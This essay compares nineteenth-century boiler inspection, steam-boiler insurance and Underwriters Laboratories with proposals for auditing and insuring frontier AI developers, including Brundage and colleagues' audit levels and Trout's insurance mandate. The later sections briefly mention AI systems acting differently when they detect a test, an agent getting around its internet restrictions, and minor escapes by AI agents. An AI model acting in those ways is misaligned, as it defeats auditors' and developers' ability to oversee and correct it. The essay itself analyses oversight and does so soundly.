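Boilers were getting safer before any law applied to them, largely because builders and engineers kept making small improvements. This supports the case that markets can deliver safety, but the federal government contributed too. In the 1830s it paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and the researchers disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules.

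Congress passed the first steamboat safety rules in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Owners now needed an inspection twice a year, but the law didn't tell inspectors what to check, and their only pay was $5 per inspection, from the owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the law. Explosions per mile halved after it passed, but they had also halved before.

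A second law, in 1852, put inspectors on the government's payroll, as western boat owners had wanted. Every year the inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The study's estimates imply that there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, compared with the 47 that occurred. Better water pumps, which spread shortly before the law, may explain part of the difference. But when the researchers tested for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850, they found nothing statistically significant, so the law probably caused much of the drop.

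Enforcement was still uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, exploded, probably killing more than 1,700. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, blames corruption and lax local inspectors. Congress put the local inspectors under a national authority in 1871.

### The Hartford insurer

Factory boilers had no federal inspectors, so in 1866 a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to the company, now called HSB, they thought insurance would give factories a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee that the inspection was good. Hartford had a reason to be strict because it lost money if its inspector missed a crack, unlike a steamboat inspector in 1838, who risked losing a customer if he was strict.

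Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a 1916 paper for actuaries, explains how the business worked. Inspection cost about half of what customers paid. For a plant with N boilers and M thousand dollars of insurance, the yearly premium in dollars was

25N + 2M + 0.10NM + L

where L adjusted for the cost of sending inspectors to remote places. A plant with four boilers and $40,000 of insurance paid $100 for inspection and overheads and $96 toward expected losses, before that adjustment.

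Hartford's founders had little data and largely guessed their first rates, but inspections soon gave them more data. Between 1906 and 1915 inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous, so insurers could learn from cracks and faulty valves as well as from explosions. Even then, Fitch thought predicting the worst accidents was as hopeless as predicting earthquakes, and recommended the best possible inspection instead. This is encouraging for AI, because an insurer can be a useful inspector without knowing the right price. But it does have to know what to look for. Boiler catastrophes were also small enough to insure. One of the worst, at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, killed 58 people and did about $250,000 of damage.

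Hartford's effect on safety across the country is less clear. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. *Steam*, a boiler manufacturer's handbook, reports 198 explosions in 1887. The number of boilers was growing quickly, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen. But insurance was voluntary, and the owners who most needed inspection could go without it. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, and Fitch says boilers in such places got relatively poor care.

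Insurers could be careless too. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 newspaper report archived by Papers Past, describes an insured boiler that exploded in Halifax, England, after more than four years without an internal examination.

Bystanders had weaker protection than owners. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes an account of a factory explosion that crushed eight children in a school playground next door. Hartford's early policies covered only the boiler, machinery and buildings, so the company paid nothing for neighbors killed in an explosion. Later policies also covered deaths and injuries for which the owner was liable, and new state laws on liability and workers' compensation made those claims larger.

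After the Brockton explosion, Massachusetts wrote its own boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how some manufacturers fought the limits on steam pressure. ASME, a private society, still writes the code, and it reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted parts of it by law. In many states an insurer's inspector can carry out the legally required inspection, so private inspection continues, but owners who refuse it face a legal penalty.

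### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers faced a similar problem in the 1890s, when their customers were installing new electrical equipment. If any badly made device started a fire, the insurer paid for the damage. Insurers couldn't examine every device, but a laboratory could test one example of each design, and every insurer could use the result.

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, set up such a laboratory. The encyclopedia article *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* lists the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as the laboratory's backers. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years*, Merrill started with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894. Underwriters Laboratories has since written more than 1,700 safety standards.

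Manufacturers now pay to have their own products tested, an arrangement that failed badly with credit ratings before 2008. It works better for product testing, partly because a heater that overheats will usually do so in the laboratory, and a lenient laboratory's mistakes show up as fires within a few years. Many retailers and building inspectors also insist on a recognized laboratory's mark, so manufacturers can't easily go without one. They can look for a more lenient laboratory, but OSHA, the workplace safety agency, decides which laboratories' marks count for much of the equipment used at work.

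### Audits of AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI inspectors. Outside experts would use confidential information to check what the most advanced developers say about safety and security. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine systems that a company uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so an audit of only OpenAI's released products would have missed the danger.

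Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so a developer that misunderstood or hid a danger could mislead them, as Boeing misled the FAA about the 737 MAX. The second level gives auditors more access, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it in the near term. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. Developers also change their systems constantly, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change.

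If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as a steamboat inspector in 1838. To limit this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want research into other ways of paying auditors, and a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know the practical difficulties.

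A harder problem is that no test comes close to showing whether an AI system will stay under control, especially if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. The 1852 pressure test, by comparison, came close to showing whether a boiler would hold. Auditors can more easily check whether a company has installed the safeguards it promised, protected its models from theft and followed its own rules. Those checks are worth having, but a company could pass all of them and still build a dangerous system.

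### Insurance against AI catastrophes

Insurance can make companies careless, but insurers can also demand precautions. Trout asks when the precautions outweigh the carelessness, and expects insurance to help most with disasters that harm outsiders, because customers already push companies to prevent everyday product failures.

Suppose a law makes a developer with $5 billion of assets buy $20 billion of insurance. A $30 million testing program would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Without insurance, the developer would skip the tests, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion and they would save it only $10 million on average. But they would save the insurer $40 million on average, so it can offer $35 million off the premium if the developer runs them. The developer would then gain $5 million, and so would the insurer on average.

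This works only if the insurer can check that the tests took place and can estimate the risk fairly well. If the insurer thought the original chance was 2 in 1,000 and that the tests would halve it, it would expect to save $20 million and wouldn't pay for them. The incentive also stops at the policy limit, much as a reactor owner's stops at the liability cap, so the insurer has no reason to pay for precautions that only make a very large disaster smaller.

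Critics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout's answer is a single specialized insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual owned by the developers, like the reactor owners' insurer. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns.

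A mutual would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. But it would have so few members that they might agree to go easy on one another, and no rival insurer would be there to expose them. Although Trout favors a market-based solution, he doesn't expect a mutual to appear without a legal mandate. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

### Ratings and incident reports

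Published safety ratings would let customers compare AI developers, just as crash-test ratings let them compare cars. Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay the claims from crashes, but no group of insurers yet has that much at stake in AI, so developers may have to pay for their own ratings. They will also train their systems to score well.

One remedy is to keep part of the test secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers gradually learn what each test rewards. In the simulation, secrecy made scores match users' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. The paper offers these results as hypotheses rather than predictions, and user satisfaction doesn't show that people other than the users are safe.

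Shared incident reports could supply some of the data that auditors and insurers lack. If one developer's agent got around its internet restrictions, other developers could check their own agents for the same weakness, as airlines do after a near miss. Developers would probably need some protection from lawsuits and bad publicity before they reported such incidents freely. Reports of AI near misses would still be harder to interpret than reports of boiler defects. Engineers understood how a cracked plate could lead to an explosion, but nobody knows how many minor escapes by AI agents to expect before a serious one.

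### Laws and promises so far

Two California bills from 2025 were meant to create a market for AI inspectors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a legal defense in injury lawsuits. That defense would have been a strong reason to seek a certificate, but it would also have weakened the threat of lawsuits, and developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

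The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has wider support but no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

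| Arrangement | Who pays the inspector | Can inspectors measure the hazard? | Is there loss data? | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat law of 1838 | The owner, per visit | Barely | Some | It can't legally carry passengers |
| Steamboat law of 1852 | The government | Yes, with a pressure test | Yes | It can't legally carry passengers |
| Hartford | The insurer, from premiums | Yes | Little at first, then plenty | It goes uninsured, until states require inspection |
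| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers at first, manufacturers now | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, from fire claims | Many stores and building inspectors reject its product |
| AI audits | Usually the developer | Security and procedures yes, loss of control hardly | Little | It breaks the law where audits are compulsory |
| Trout's insurance mandate | The insurer, from premiums | The same | None for catastrophes | It breaks the law |
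| White House accord | Probably the developer | The same | Little | Nothing, legally |

Compulsory audits in Illinois would avoid the problem Hartford had with owners who stayed out. But the 1838 law was also compulsory, and it achieved little because inspectors had no standard to apply and depended on the owners for their fees. How well the Illinois audits worked would therefore depend largely on how the state defines an independent auditor and what it expects auditors to check.

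The accord's weakness is that it doesn't penalize companies that ignore it. Large customers could do so by refusing to buy from a developer without a satisfactory audit, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to start with their own purchases, especially for health and defense. That would put pressure on any company that sells to cautious buyers, but much less on a developer that lets anyone download its model for free.
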